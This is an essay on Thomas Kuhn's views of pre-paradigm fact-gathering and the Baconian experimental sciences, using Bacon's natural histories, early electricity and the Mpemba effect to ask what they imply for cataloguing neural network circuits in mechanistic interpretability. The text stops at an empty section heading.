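# Kuhn on the Baconian sciences and early fact-gathering, and what his views imply for cataloguing neural network circuits

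## Why is a historian of physics cited in arguments about neural networks?

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) changed how scholars describe the growth of science. He wrote about astronomy, optics, electricity and heat. He did not write about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, but people who study the insides of those programs cite him. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes his account of immature sciences as "eerily reminiscent" of its own field. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term built from Kuhn's vocabulary. To understand the comparison, a reader needs to know that vocabulary and roughly what these researchers collect.

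Kuhn came to history from physics. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 1949 for work on the theory of solids. In 1947, Harvard's president, James Conant, had asked him to help with a course that taught science through historical cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, the turning point came one summer day that year, when he could make no sense of Aristotle's treatment of motion in the *Physics*. He had been reading it with Newton's ideas in mind, and it made sense once he read it with the assumptions of Aristotle's own time. From then on he wanted to do philosophy by way of history. He opposed the view, which he blamed partly on introductory courses, that science is a stockpile of facts that scientists slowly build up.

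### Paradigms, and the time before them

Kuhn's alternative relies on the concept of a *paradigm*. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of the 1962 book, he uses the word for a concrete achievement that a research community accepts as its model for choosing and solving further problems. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's chemistry are two examples. A paradigm has to be striking enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and it has to leave them many problems to solve. Kuhn compares it to a judge's decision in the common law, because later researchers work out what it means for new cases rather than copying it.

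They then do *normal science*, research that takes the paradigm for granted and solves the problems it raises. Much of this research is highly selective fact-gathering. Astronomers measured the positions of stars with increasing precision because their theory had made those positions worth knowing. Almost a century after Newton's *Principia*, Atwood invented a machine that gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law. Kuhn remarks that measurements made with this machine would have meant nothing without the *Principia*. Similarly, nobody would have tried to measure the gravitational constant, as Cavendish did in the 1790s, without Newton's theory.

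The *pre-paradigm period* is the time before nearly all members of a field accept one paradigm, when rival schools argue over fundamentals. Kuhn's plainest example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. Some experimenters held that attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing were the basic phenomena, and they explained repulsion away as a sort of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that could run through conductors, so they focused on conduction. Each school had trouble explaining the effects that its rivals emphasized.

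Several believers in the fluid then had the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar, and he and his immediate successors developed a theory that explained nearly all the known effects about equally well, though it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electrical researchers adopted it anyway. Kuhn says that between about 1740 and 1780 they became able, for the first time, to take the foundations of their field for granted and do narrower, more exact work.

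Kuhn came to think that the label "pre-paradigm" is slightly misleading. In a 1969 postscript he conceded that he had used "paradigm" in two senses, for a single achievement that serves as a model and for the whole constellation of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. He also conceded that the rival schools of a young science have paradigms of their own. He now thought that when a field matures, its researchers acquire a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solutions and more or less guarantees that a clever person will succeed. So a pre-paradigm field may have many people with firm views and good examples, but it lacks an achievement that guides the field as a whole.

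### Bacon's storehouse

People without a paradigm still gather facts, and some 340 years before Kuhn's book the English lawyer and statesman Francis Bacon (1561–1626) had made a programme of it. In 1620, while he was lord chancellor, Bacon published the first instalments of what he called the Great Instauration, a plan in six parts for rebuilding all human knowledge. One part was a new method of reasoning from observations. Another was to be the observations themselves, in the form of *natural histories*. A natural history in this sense is a collection of observations and experiments on one subject, such as heat or wind, made before or without a theory of it. (The word "history" has its old meaning of an inquiry or report here, and nothing to do with the past.)

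Bacon gave directions for the compilers in *Preparative Toward Natural and Experimental History*, which he printed in the same volume. It ends with a catalogue of 130 histories he wanted written, from comets and the magnet to honey, basket-making and "Jugglers and Mountebanks". Compilers were to include the commonplace and the filthy along with the rare, because a fact mattered for its later use to philosophy, not for its own interest. He was especially keen on the crafts. He observed that knowing a crab turns red when cooked is of no use at the dinner table, but bricks also turn red when baked, and somebody investigating redness might want both facts. Compilers should give weights and measures wherever they could, mark doubtful reports as doubtful, and expressly denounce popular falsehoods (that garlic weakens a magnet, for instance) so that they would no longer trouble the sciences. They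 could leave out quotations from old authors, fine writing and endless pictures of minor varieties. The result would be "a granary and storehouse" that people would visit when they needed something, though it would be unpleasant to live in.

Bacon wanted a natural history compiled first because he thought philosophers had always pronounced on nature after looking at too little of it. He wrote that without such a history, all the wits of all the ages working together would make no progress worthy of the human race, but that with one, the investigation of nature would be "the work of a few years". In his dedication of *The Great Instauration*, he asked King James to have the collecting done, saying that he had "provided the machine" but that the material still had to come from the facts of nature.

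Bacon's machine was his method of induction, which he illustrated with heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* describes the procedure. The investigator draws up one table of things that have heat, such as the sun's rays, a second of comparable things that lack it, such as the moon's rays, and a third of things that have it in different degrees. Any candidate for the nature of heat must be present when heat is present, absent when it is absent, and vary as it varies. Light is ruled out because moonlight has no heat. After enough rounds of elimination, the remaining candidate is taken to be the nature of heat.

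Bacon did more than collect facts. Historians who have gone through the natural histories he compiled find experiments that he designed to test theories, and he distinguished blind experimentation from the guided kind. But he expected most of the collecting to come before the theory, and he thought almost anyone could do it.

### What there is to collect in a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in *layers*. The input, say the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one and passes that on, and the last list is the answer, for instance a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its *activation*. In a simple network a neuron multiplies each activation from the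 layer before by a number of its own, a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The *x*'s are the earlier neurons' activations, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is the constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

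During training, an automatic procedure sets the weights by gradually adjusting them, over many examples, towards values that give better answers. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. The engineers can print out every weight in the finished network and still not know how it gets from the photograph to the word "car".

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as reverse engineering, ideally down to something as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The basic unit of description is the *feature*, a property of the input or of the computation that researchers think the network represents internally, such as a curved edge, a dog's snout or the state of Texas.

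Many neurons do not stand for a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as they can tell, it is not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Researchers therefore often identify a feature with a *direction*, a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. The definition is still not settled. Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", and prefer to define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, whether or not a human could name them.

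A *circuit* is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable part of its computation. For Olah and colleagues, the components are features, and the weights connect them. One of their examples is a neuron fairly late in InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining earlier features for wheels and windows. It becomes active when there are windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom.

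A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weights can do this. One input is 1 if there is a wheel at the bottom and 0 if not, and the other is 1 if there is a window at the top and 0 if not. Both have a weight of 1, and the constant is −1.5. A wheel or a window alone gives 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. Both together give 2 − 1.5, so it outputs 0.5. The real circuit has far more weights, but a person can read a rule off them in the same way.

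### How a researcher establishes a circuit

The work starts with observation. A researcher runs many images through the network, records the activations and looks at which images make a given neuron respond most. She can also draw test images herself, or have a computer generate from scratch an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues did all of this for a family of neurons that respond to curves. They also rotated images that activated one of these neurons, and found that as it stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation started. Then they traced the weights leading into the family from earlier layers.

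Activations alone can mislead, because a component might be active whenever a car is in the picture and still contribute nothing to the answer. So the researcher makes an *intervention*. She changes one component, by switching it off, boosting it, swapping in another value or editing a weight, and compares the new output with the original. In the toy car detector, setting the wheel's weight to zero leaves a total of 1 − 1.5 even when the picture contains a whole car, so the neuron should not activate. If it did, the explanation based on wheels and windows would be wrong. Olah and colleagues test their understanding of a circuit by whether they can predict what will change when they edit the weights. They went further with the curve neurons, setting all the weights by hand using only their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

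Researchers use the same procedure on language models, the networks behind chatbots. A team at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs Austin. It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have stored the pairing of the two cities. The team mapped the features that were active between question and answer, found a group related to Texas, and treated the map as a hypothesis to test by intervention. If the model does go by way of Texas, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to Sacramento. The researchers report that they could see the Texas step and manipulate it.

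Each such finding concerns only one piece of computation, usually in one network, and even the good ones are incomplete. Olah and colleagues say, for example, that the curve neurons have many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The record of these findings, accumulated in papers and databases, is a *circuit catalogue*. Olah and colleagues suggest that it could grow into something like a "periodic table of visual features" if different networks turn out to contain the same features.

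### Two claims and a question

Kuhn made two claims about young sciences that bear on cataloguing neural network circuits. In 1962 he wrote that fact-gathering is nearly random before a field has a paradigm, because all facts that might pertain to the subject seem equally relevant. In a 1976 essay, which Klein (2016) summarises in *Kuhn in the Cold War*, he distinguished the classical sciences from the "Baconian" experimental sciences. The classical sciences, such as astronomy, had been mathematical since antiquity. The Baconian sciences, such as electricity and heat, produced vast natural histories and stayed separate from the mathematical tradition until well into the nineteenth century.

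The first diagnosis is that the fact-gatherers lack an agreed model of good work, and the second is that they lack mathematics. A field might well get one of these long before the other. Researchers who find and record circuits have to ask which problem they have, and whether their growing record is the start of a science or a collection of facts that later theorists will mostly discard.

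## Why did Kuhn call early fact-gathering nearly random?

Kuhn wanted to explain why sciences take so long to agree on fundamentals. In *The Route to Normal Science* he lists fields whose members spent long periods arguing over them: the study of motion before Aristotle, of heat before Joseph Black, of chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and of geology before Hutton. The study of heredity got its first universally accepted paradigms later still, and he leaves open which parts of social science have one yet. Part of his explanation is that people in such a field have no good way to choose which facts to collect.

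### From equal relevance to a morass

Any subject offers far more observations than anybody could write down, so a collector has to choose. Without a paradigm, or at least a candidate for one, to show which facts are worth collecting, all the facts that could possibly bear on the subject are likely to seem equally relevant. Scientific training and care don't solve this. Kuhn points out in his introduction that somebody who knows how to be scientific, but knows nothing about electricity or chemistry, could legitimately reach any of several incompatible conclusions, and which one he reaches may depend on the experiment he happens to do first.

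Kuhn thinks the early collector records whatever is easy to get, because he has no reason to look for obscure information. He gathers what casual observation and simple experiments turn up, along with some less obvious facts from crafts such as medicine, calendar making and metallurgy. Craftsmen already know things that nobody would stumble on by accident, which is why Kuhn thinks technology has often been vital to the birth of new sciences. He calls the resulting collection of facts a "morass".

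Kuhn's description of early fact-gathering as nearly random makes more sense if "random" means random with respect to what will later matter, since a collector who takes whatever lies nearest isn't choosing by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 observable facts about heat and that 10 of them will matter to a later theory. Someone who records 100 facts without knowing which ones will matter will get one of the ten, on average. If the ten show up only in special apparatus, someone who records the 100 handiest facts will get none. Kuhn thinks that a person exploring nature casually or at random might never have discovered the Leyden jar.

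Kuhn finds some evidence in the history of electricity that a shortage of facts was not the problem. Writers in the first four decades of the eighteenth century knew far more electrical phenomena than their sixteenth-century predecessors. In the half-century after 1740, researchers added few new kinds of phenomena. Yet to Kuhn, electrical writings from the last third of the eighteenth century seem to differ more from those of the early eighteenth century than those do from sixteenth-century writings. This is one historian's impression, but if it is right, the field changed most during a period when researchers were discovering few new kinds of phenomena.

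Kuhn also didn't think that more measuring would have helped the early fact-gatherers. He writes that history offers no support for "so excessively Baconian a method" as finding quantitative laws by looking through measurements made for their own sake, though people often say that scientists work this way. One of his examples is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. He argues that nobody could have conceived Boyle's experiments until people recognised air as an elastic fluid, to which they could apply the existing theory of fluids at rest. So in 1962 Kuhn thought the paradigm came before the quantitative law. The example doesn't separate the two cleanly, because the theory that Boyle's contemporaries borrowed was already partly mathematical.

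### Three faults in the histories

Kuhn criticizes seventeenth-century natural histories for mixing revealing facts with intractable ones, leaving out details that later mattered, and including reports that nobody can now confirm.

Kuhn's examples of facts that were mixed together are heating by mixture and the warmth of dung heaps. If you pour hot water into cold, the result settles at a temperature in between, and problems of this kind later became model applications of the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. A dung heap is warm because microbes are digesting it, and for a long time no theory of heat could explain it. In *The new Organon*, the 1620 book that explains his method of induction, Bacon lists hot things, with the sun's rays at number 1 and fresh horse dung at number 21. The list also includes damp hay, quicklime sprinkled with water, wool, and "Other instances" at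 number 28.

Bacon's list is a jumble because he wanted instances that were as unlike each other as possible, gathered "without premature speculation". He expected his method of elimination to sort them out afterwards, but this works only if all the entries are cases of the same thing. Entry 25 is herbs that feel hot on the tongue, although Bacon notes that they aren't warm to the hand. If an investigator counts them as hot, strict elimination could rule out the correct account of heat because the herbs don't fit it.

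Kuhn says that every description leaves something out, and he gives an example from electricity. Chaff held near a rubbed glass rod jumps to the rod and then bounces off. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention the bounce, because it seemed to be a mechanical effect, like a ball coming off a wall. Researchers later recognised it as electrical repulsion. The chaff picks up charge from the rod, and the rod then repels it.

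Kuhn attributes the reports that can't be confirmed to casual collectors, who seldom have the time or tools to be critical. His example is heating by *antiperistasis*, an old idea that a quality grows stronger when its opposite surrounds it, so that a warm body might suddenly get hotter in the cold. In a footnote, he quotes Bacon's statement that slightly warm water freezes more easily than water that is quite cold.

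### The trouble with warm water

This example was an unlucky choice, because in 1969 Erasto Mpemba, a Tanzanian student, and the physicist Denis Osborne published experiments in which hot water started to freeze sooner than cold. Mpemba had noticed something similar at school, when his hot ice-cream mixture froze before another boy's. In *Speedups in nonequilibrium thermal relaxation*, Teza, Bechhoefer and colleagues (2025) trace reports of such effects back to Aristotle, and say that the controversy continues and that results with water are still hard to reproduce.

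In *Hot water can freeze faster than cold*, Jeng objects that Kuhn cited no evidence that the effect can't be confirmed, and adds that several papers had already confirmed it when Kuhn wrote. The first objection is fair, but the second fails, at least against the 1962 book, because the modern papers Jeng cites as reporting the effect itself all appeared in 1969 or later. Jeng quotes the 1970 edition.

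Physicists still disagree about the Mpemba effect, the claim that hot water can freeze faster than cold. Burridge and Linden found that hot water takes longer than cold to reach 0 °C. Katz (2017), in *Reply to Burridge & Linden*, answered that the traditional claim was about freezing, not cooling, and predicted that the effect would occur only in hard water. Klimov and Finkelstein (2025), in *The Mpemba Effect in Pure Water Has a Stochastic Origin*, compared samples that started at 20 °C and 70 °C. The hot water started to freeze first in about a third of cases when the freezer was just above −7 °C, but never when it was below −8 °C.

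They put this down to chance. Ice needs a tiny seed crystal to start growing, and when the freezer is barely cold enough, the wait for a seed varies so much that it can cancel the cold sample's head start. By their estimate, a seed takes minutes to form in a small test tube at 7 degrees below freezing, and weeks at 6. But *Faster Heat Transfer Clarifies the Unexpected Twist in the Simultaneous Freezing* (2025) reports a more regular effect. When hot and cold cups were put together into a freezer saturated with substances that help ice to form, the hot water froze faster and to a greater depth, particularly when the temperature difference was large. If that result holds up, chance in seed formation can't fully explain the effect. Physicists have also found analogous effects in colloids and quantum systems, and *Understanding the Mpemba Effect through a Rule of Thumb* (Yaacoby, 2026) treats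 the general version as a well-defined phenomenon, though that doesn't settle what happens in a cup of water.

Bacon's sentence is therefore a better example of a report that nobody could check than of a false one. He doesn't give the vessel, the quantity of water or the air temperature, or say whether "frozen" means the first ice or a solid block. These details matter a great deal. Teza and colleagues describe an experimenter, Brownridge, whose hot water froze first 28 times out of 28, but only after he had put it in a vial chosen because water froze readily in it, and put the cold water in a vial where it did not.

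The example also illustrates Kuhn's starting point about relevance. Jeng observes that there is no end to the conditions an experimenter could vary, from the gas dissolved in the water to the colour of the container, and that without a theory to narrow them down, the experimenter could only collect facts at random. Some early writers saw this problem and were less casual than Kuhn makes the early collectors sound. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon insisted that hot water freezes faster than cold when poured on ice, but that cold water freezes first when the two are in separate vessels.

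### What the claim leaves room for

Kuhn calls early fact-gathering "far more nearly random" than later research, which is a more cautious claim than calling it random. He also says that this kind of collecting has been essential to the origin of many significant sciences, so on his view a morass of facts is no reason to stop collecting.

Ancient statics (the study of bodies in balance), dynamics and geometrical optics (the study of light rays) escaped this morass. People in these fields had also collected facts with little guidance from theory, but the facts were clear enough to produce a first paradigm. Kuhn doesn't explain why in this passage. A likely reason is that anybody with a ruler can find the regularity in a lever or a mirror, but not in a dung heap. Students of motion and of statics still argued over fundamentals early on.

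Kuhn also excludes from this pattern fields like mathematics and astronomy, which had firm paradigms before recorded history, and fields like biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. The second exclusion matters for any new science that takes its tools and people from older ones, because its researchers may already have some idea of which facts are relevant. Kuhn's account of early fact-gathering would then fit them only partly.

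### Can collecting be random and guided at once?

Kuhn seems to contradict himself. He says that without a paradigm all the facts are likely to seem equally relevant. A page later he says that nobody can interpret a natural history without some implicit theory and method, which permits "selection, evaluation, and criticism". But if a collector always has beliefs to select by, some facts should seem more relevant to him than others.

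People need beliefs to collect facts as well as to interpret them. The compilers left out the chaff's bounce, for example, because they already had a view of what counted as electrical.

Kuhn says that if the beliefs that guide a collector aren't already in the collection of facts, they must come from outside: from the metaphysics of the day, from another science, or from personal and historical accident. In his introduction he asks what beliefs about the stars a man brings to the study of chemistry. Those beliefs will guide him, but there is no particular reason to expect them to lead him to the facts that matter in chemistry. Other collectors bring different beliefs, so although each has reasons for his choices, the pooled record can still be nearly random with respect to what a later theory will need.

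On this reading the two statements are consistent, but Kuhn has to give up the claim that the facts look "equally relevant" to each collector. They are equally relevant only in the sense that nobody in the field can convince the others that one fact is more relevant than another.

In Kuhn's account of competing schools, each school has a candidate for a paradigm, which a lone collector lacks. Before Newton, one school took light to be particles given off by bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third thought that the medium interacted with something the eye gave off. Each school concentrated on the optical effects that its theory explained best, and either added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature.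 Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, although he calls the result of their work "something less than science".

The pre-paradigm period therefore covers two different conditions. In one, people collect facts casually, with no serious theory to follow. In the other, rival schools do directed research but disagree about the direction. "Nearly random" fits the casual collecting much better. The problem with rival schools may instead be that they can't combine their results.

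Kuhn thinks a field usually gets past nearly random fact-gathering when one school wins, and that the winning school benefits from its one-sidedness. A narrow interest in conduction led some believers in an electrical fluid to the Leyden jar. Franklin's paradigm later narrowed the work of the whole field in the same way, and more effectively. Kuhn takes the gain in efficiency as evidence for a social version of Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Unlike a list of hot things, a definite theory makes predictions that could fail, so even a person whose theory is wrong knows which experiment to try next and may learn from it that he is wrong.

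One-sidedness doesn't always help, however. The school that took attraction to be basic was one-sided too, and its members put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Kuhn's example is about the school that guessed well. The electricians needed at least one school to have a useful bias, which was more likely with several schools than with one.

Kuhn borrowed the remark from Bacon, who opposed aimless collecting. In the same 1620 book, *Novum Organum*, Bacon wanted the mind "guided at every step" and complained that people owed their existing inventions to chance and experiment rather than to science. The two men disagree mainly about when theory should come in, since Kuhn thought that a collector needs some theory before he can know what to collect.

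### Using the three faults as a checklist

Kuhn could see the mixing and the omissions because he knew how the story came out. A compiler in 1620 had no means of knowing that mixtures would be revealing and dung heaps would not. Anybody who wants to look for the same faults in a collection that is still growing has to ask about things that people can check now:

1. Mixing. Can the compilers say which entries they would build a theory on first, and why? If they can't rank the entries at all, they are in the position of somebody reading Bacon's list. They should also ask whether all the entries under one name are the same kind of thing, as the hot herbs and the sun's rays were not.

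2. Omission. What do the compilers see and not write down, because they think it belongs to some other subject or is a fault of the apparatus? They are badly placed to answer this themselves. One test is to have somebody with a rival theory repeat a few of the observations and compare the two records. Another precaution is to keep the raw observations, so that a later reader can go back for the bounce.

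3. Unconfirmable reports. Does each entry give enough detail for a stranger to repeat the observation, and has a stranger done so? The dispute over warm water suggests recording the conditions under which an effect fails as well as those under which it appears. Of the three faults this is the easiest to measure, since anyone can draw a sample of entries, try to reproduce them and count the failures.

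## What did Kuhn mean by the Baconian sciences?

In 1962 Kuhn noticed that ancient statics and geometrical optics had escaped the usual morass of early fact-gathering, but he didn't explain why. He put those fields in a group of their own in his 1976 essay "Mathematical versus Experimental Traditions in the Development of Physical Science," which he reprinted in 1977 as the third chapter of his collection *The Essential Tension*. He argued that the physical sciences of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were two clusters of fields, which grew in different ways and stayed mostly separate.

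The idea came out of a teaching problem. When Kuhn moved from Harvard to Berkeley in 1956, he had to give a survey course on the history of science, which he had never taught or taken. The standard plan covered ancient and medieval science first, then modern science from the seventeenth century on. In a 1995 interview he said that this "just doesn't work". Astronomy, mechanics and parts of optics began in antiquity and reached their first high point in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, while the experimental fields scarcely existed in antiquity. So he taught the story up to Newton in the autumn, then returned to the start of the seventeenth century in the spring, beginning with Bacon and Boyle.

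Kuhn also wanted to settle a dispute that Klein places in the context of Cold War politics. In 1938 the American sociologist Robert Merton had argued that Protestant values favoured early modern science, and that technical and economic problems influenced what scientists chose to study. The historian Rupert Hall replied in 1959 that the Scientific Revolution (the remaking of European science in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries) came from scholars arguing with other scholars, and that capitalism and Protestantism had little to do with it. Kuhn thought Merton was right about the experimental fields, where crafts and commerce mattered, and Hall was right about astronomy and mechanics.

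### The two clusters

The fullest account of the scheme is in Schuster's *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of Following Koyré* (2018). Schuster is a historian whose doctoral dissertation Kuhn co-supervised. The table combines Schuster's account with Klein's.

| | Classical sciences | Baconian sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Astronomy, statics, harmonics, geometrical optics, the study of motion, mathematics itself | Electricity, magnetism, heat, chemistry, and optics from Newton onward |
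| Age | Ancient, with radical changes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries | New in the seventeenth century, with roots in alchemy, natural magic and the crafts |
| Use of experiment | Secondary to theory | Central, and often forceful |
| Instruments | Owed little to new ones | Depended on them |
| Practitioners | Scholars with mathematical training | Mostly amateurs, except in chemistry |
| Links to crafts | Weak | Strong, since workshops made the instruments and were themselves worth studying |
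| Typical products | Mathematical theories | Natural and experimental histories |

Experiments served different purposes in the classical and Baconian sciences. Alexandre Koyré, the historian Kuhn most admired, thought that Galileo used experiments to check laws he had already reached by reasoning, and Kuhn accepted much of this view of the classical sciences. Baconian experimenters more often wanted to find out what would happen. They created conditions that seldom occur in nature, which required equipment such as a pump that could empty a jar of air. Klein quotes Kuhn's remark that in "less than a century physical science became instrumental".

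Kuhn used "Baconian" to describe a style of work and a way of justifying it. The name is a little misleading, because these experimenters didn't generally follow Bacon's procedure of drawing up tables and eliminating candidate explanations. According to Schuster, Kuhn thought that people had long studied heat, magnets and chemical reactions in scattered ways, and that from about 1650 these inquiries took a new form in the name of Baconian method and experiment.

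Baconian experimenters also had theories, and in 1976 Kuhn named some of the outside beliefs that guided them. Hermeticism, a Renaissance tradition of magical philosophy, drew people to study electricity and magnetism. The followers of Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century physician, raised the standing of chemistry. Bacon's followers kept the experiments and the hope of useful results but dropped the magic. Then Robert Boyle, Robert Hooke and others added the *corpuscular* philosophy, which explained natural phenomena by the shapes and motions of tiny particles.

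Kuhn thought that the corpuscular philosophy guided experiments only loosely, and that the results hardly affected it. One reason may be that people could choose the shape of invisible particles to suit each result, so few results could prove them wrong. The French chemist Nicolas Lemery, for example, explained the sharpness of acids by giving their particles sharp points. Kuhn thought the corpuscular philosophy helped only where people adapted it to the needs of a particular area of research.

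### Newton on both sides

In 1962 Kuhn listed Newton's *Principia* and *Opticks* together as books that had defined a field's problems and methods for later generations, but in his 1976 scheme they belong to different clusters.

The *Principia* (1687) is a work of classical science. Newton derives the paths of planets and falling bodies mathematically from laws of motion and a law of gravity. An ancient astronomer would have recognised the subject and the style, though not the results.

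The *Opticks* (1704) is mostly a book of experiments. Newton passes sunlight through prisms in a darkened room to show that white light is a mixture of colours, and he ends with a series of queries about heat, chemistry, electricity and other subjects. Like the *Principia*, the book includes many measurements, but its argument depends on the results of the experiments.

Optics appears on both sides of the table for the same reason. Ancient optics was the geometry of rays, for example where a ray goes after it strikes a mirror. Geometry can't explain what light is or why a prism spreads it into colours, and Newton investigated the colours by experiment. Kuhn thought this work briefly joined the two traditions, which then stayed separate for about another century.

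### Why they stayed apart

Kuhn held that the two clusters remained distinct well into the nineteenth century. This was partly because they had little to offer each other. A mathematician needed definite quantities and some assumption about how they were related, and a Baconian history of heat contained neither. An amateur electrician could find new effects without any mathematics. Chemistry was less dominated by amateurs, since people could make a living at it through medicine and pharmacy, but it was still not mathematical.

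Kuhn also thought the traditions flourished in different places. He accepted Merton's link between Protestantism and science for the experimental fields, but argued that Catholics on the Continent, such as Blaise Pascal, had mainly advanced the mathematical ones. This pattern can only be a tendency, because Pascal also did experimental work. In 1648 he had his brother-in-law carry a barometer up a mountain to see whether the mercury would fall, and it did.

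Pickstone (2016), in *From Structures and Tensions in Science to Configurational Histories*, values the essay more than Kuhn's work on paradigms. He thinks it shows that science was never one thing, and that its history is better described as a changing relation between contrasting traditions. The essay also helps explain what historians sometimes call the second scientific revolution, when the two traditions began to combine around 1800. Pickstone regrets that hardly any historians of physics have built on the essay, though he too sees its omission of natural philosophy as a large gap.

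### Three stages and a test

Schuster finds three stages in Kuhn's account of how the Baconian sciences matured.

From the late seventeenth century until well into the eighteenth, people mainly compiled histories. Towards the middle of the eighteenth century, they began to experiment more systematically, looking for sets of related phenomena and explaining them with ideas about particles and similar concepts. These theories were still mostly qualitative, but they matched particular experiments much better than earlier theories had. In the last third of the century, some parts of these fields became quantitative, and mathematicians could work on them.

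Kuhn calls the Baconian sciences "underdeveloped" during their compiling stage. He considers a field developed when it has "a body of consistent theory capable of producing refined predictions". Astronomy met this standard early. Johannes Kepler proposed that planets move in ellipses partly because he wanted his theory to agree with Tycho Brahe's observations to within their small margin of error. An astronomer with a vaguer theory or worse observations would have had no reason to give up circles.

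To pass Kuhn's test, a theory has to make predictions precise enough that a small disagreement with measurement matters. A long list of measurements doesn't pass, and neither does a theory that explains everything after the fact. The test is harsh, because by this standard several generations of careful experimenters had produced almost nothing that counted. Klein quotes a remark Kuhn made in 1968, when he was already working towards the essay, that research in the Baconian fields had added little to the understanding of nature in the seventeenth century.

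The clusters stayed distinct into the nineteenth century even though parts of electricity and heat were quantitative by the 1780s. Kuhn says only that some portions of these fields changed in the last third of the eighteenth century, and a field can contain one good mathematical theory while most of the people in it go on working as before.

### Two dates for the maturity of electricity

Kuhn wrote in 1962 that acquiring a paradigm is a sign of maturity in a field. The study of electricity got its paradigm from Franklin, so by this standard it matured around the middle of the eighteenth century.

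By Kuhn's 1976 test, the study of electricity was not yet fully developed. Franklin's theory was largely qualitative. It implies that two positively charged balls will repel each other, but not how much weaker the repulsion becomes when the distance between them doubles. The repulsion falls to a quarter, but electricians could rely on that figure only after Charles Coulomb's measurements in the 1780s. So for this part of electricity, the two standards give dates about a generation apart.

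That much could be a difference in wording. Kuhn might have said that a field becomes mature when its members agree and becomes fully developed when its theory predicts precisely. The order of events is the same in both texts, since Schuster matches the stage of systematic experiment with the arrival of first paradigms in *Structure*.

Schuster's main objection concerns the period before the paradigm. He argues that Kuhn left two incompatible accounts of how experimental sciences begin, and he first made this argument in *Natural Philosophy, Experiment and Discourse* (Schuster and Watchirs, 1990).

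In Kuhn's 1962 account, Franklin's work marks the break between a period of schools and a science of electricity. After that, progress looks almost automatic. Kuhn treats the later mathematical work of Coulomb, Henry Cavendish and Siméon Denis Poisson as drawing out what Franklin's paradigm already contained. Schuster thinks this reads later knowledge back into the paradigm. An electrician who fully understands the Leyden jar knows that electricity cannot flow through the glass but can still repel electricity on the other side. Kuhn writes as though electricians grasped this distinction at the moment they accepted Franklin's paradigm.

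In the 1976 account, by contrast, the Baconian sciences exist from the seventeenth century onward and gradually improve. If the compilers of 1680 and the mathematicians of 1790 were practising the same science at different levels of maturity, something must have made both groups scientific. Schuster calls this "scientificity" and complains that Kuhn relied on it without explaining it.

Schuster is right that the two accounts conflict, since the early electricians were either practising an immature science or not yet practising one. Kuhn's 1962 remark about scientists who produced "something less than science" already raises this problem.

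### The concession of 1969

Kuhn's 1969 postscript to *Structure* falls between the two accounts and moves towards the later one. In it, he granted that the rival schools have paradigms too, so a field's transition to maturity depends on the kind of paradigm it has rather than on getting its first.

Schuster thinks this distinction makes little difference. Kuhn himself had described the school that treated electricity as a fluid as quite effective before Franklin. If that school already had a paradigm and was solving problems, the transition only meant that electricians agreed more and solved more puzzles. Schuster adds that Kuhn can't explain how the rival schools recognised that one of them was better at solving puzzles, when each had its own idea of which puzzles mattered.

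Kuhn has a partial reply. The fluid school did poorly with attraction and repulsion, which the theory of Franklin and his successors explained about as well as it explained conduction. A member of another school could check whether the new theory covered the effects he cared about, and because it did, he didn't have to change his mind about which effects were important. The two kinds of paradigm do differ in how many effects they cover, but this is a difference of degree. It supports something closer to the gradual change Kuhn described in 1976 than to the sharp break he described in 1962.

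Schuster has his own explanation of how the experimental fields formed. He thinks Kuhn overlooked *natural philosophy*, the long-running contest between general systems that tried to explain matter, causes and the structure of the universe. Early experimenters used the vocabulary of these systems to describe what their apparatus was doing, then used the results to attack rival systems. As apparatus and results accumulated in an area such as electricity, the experimenters developed more specialised ways of talking about them and gradually stopped trying to explain everything else. On this view, electricity became a separate field as a by-product of these broader arguments, without needing a single founding breakthrough.

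### What each account would ask of a young field

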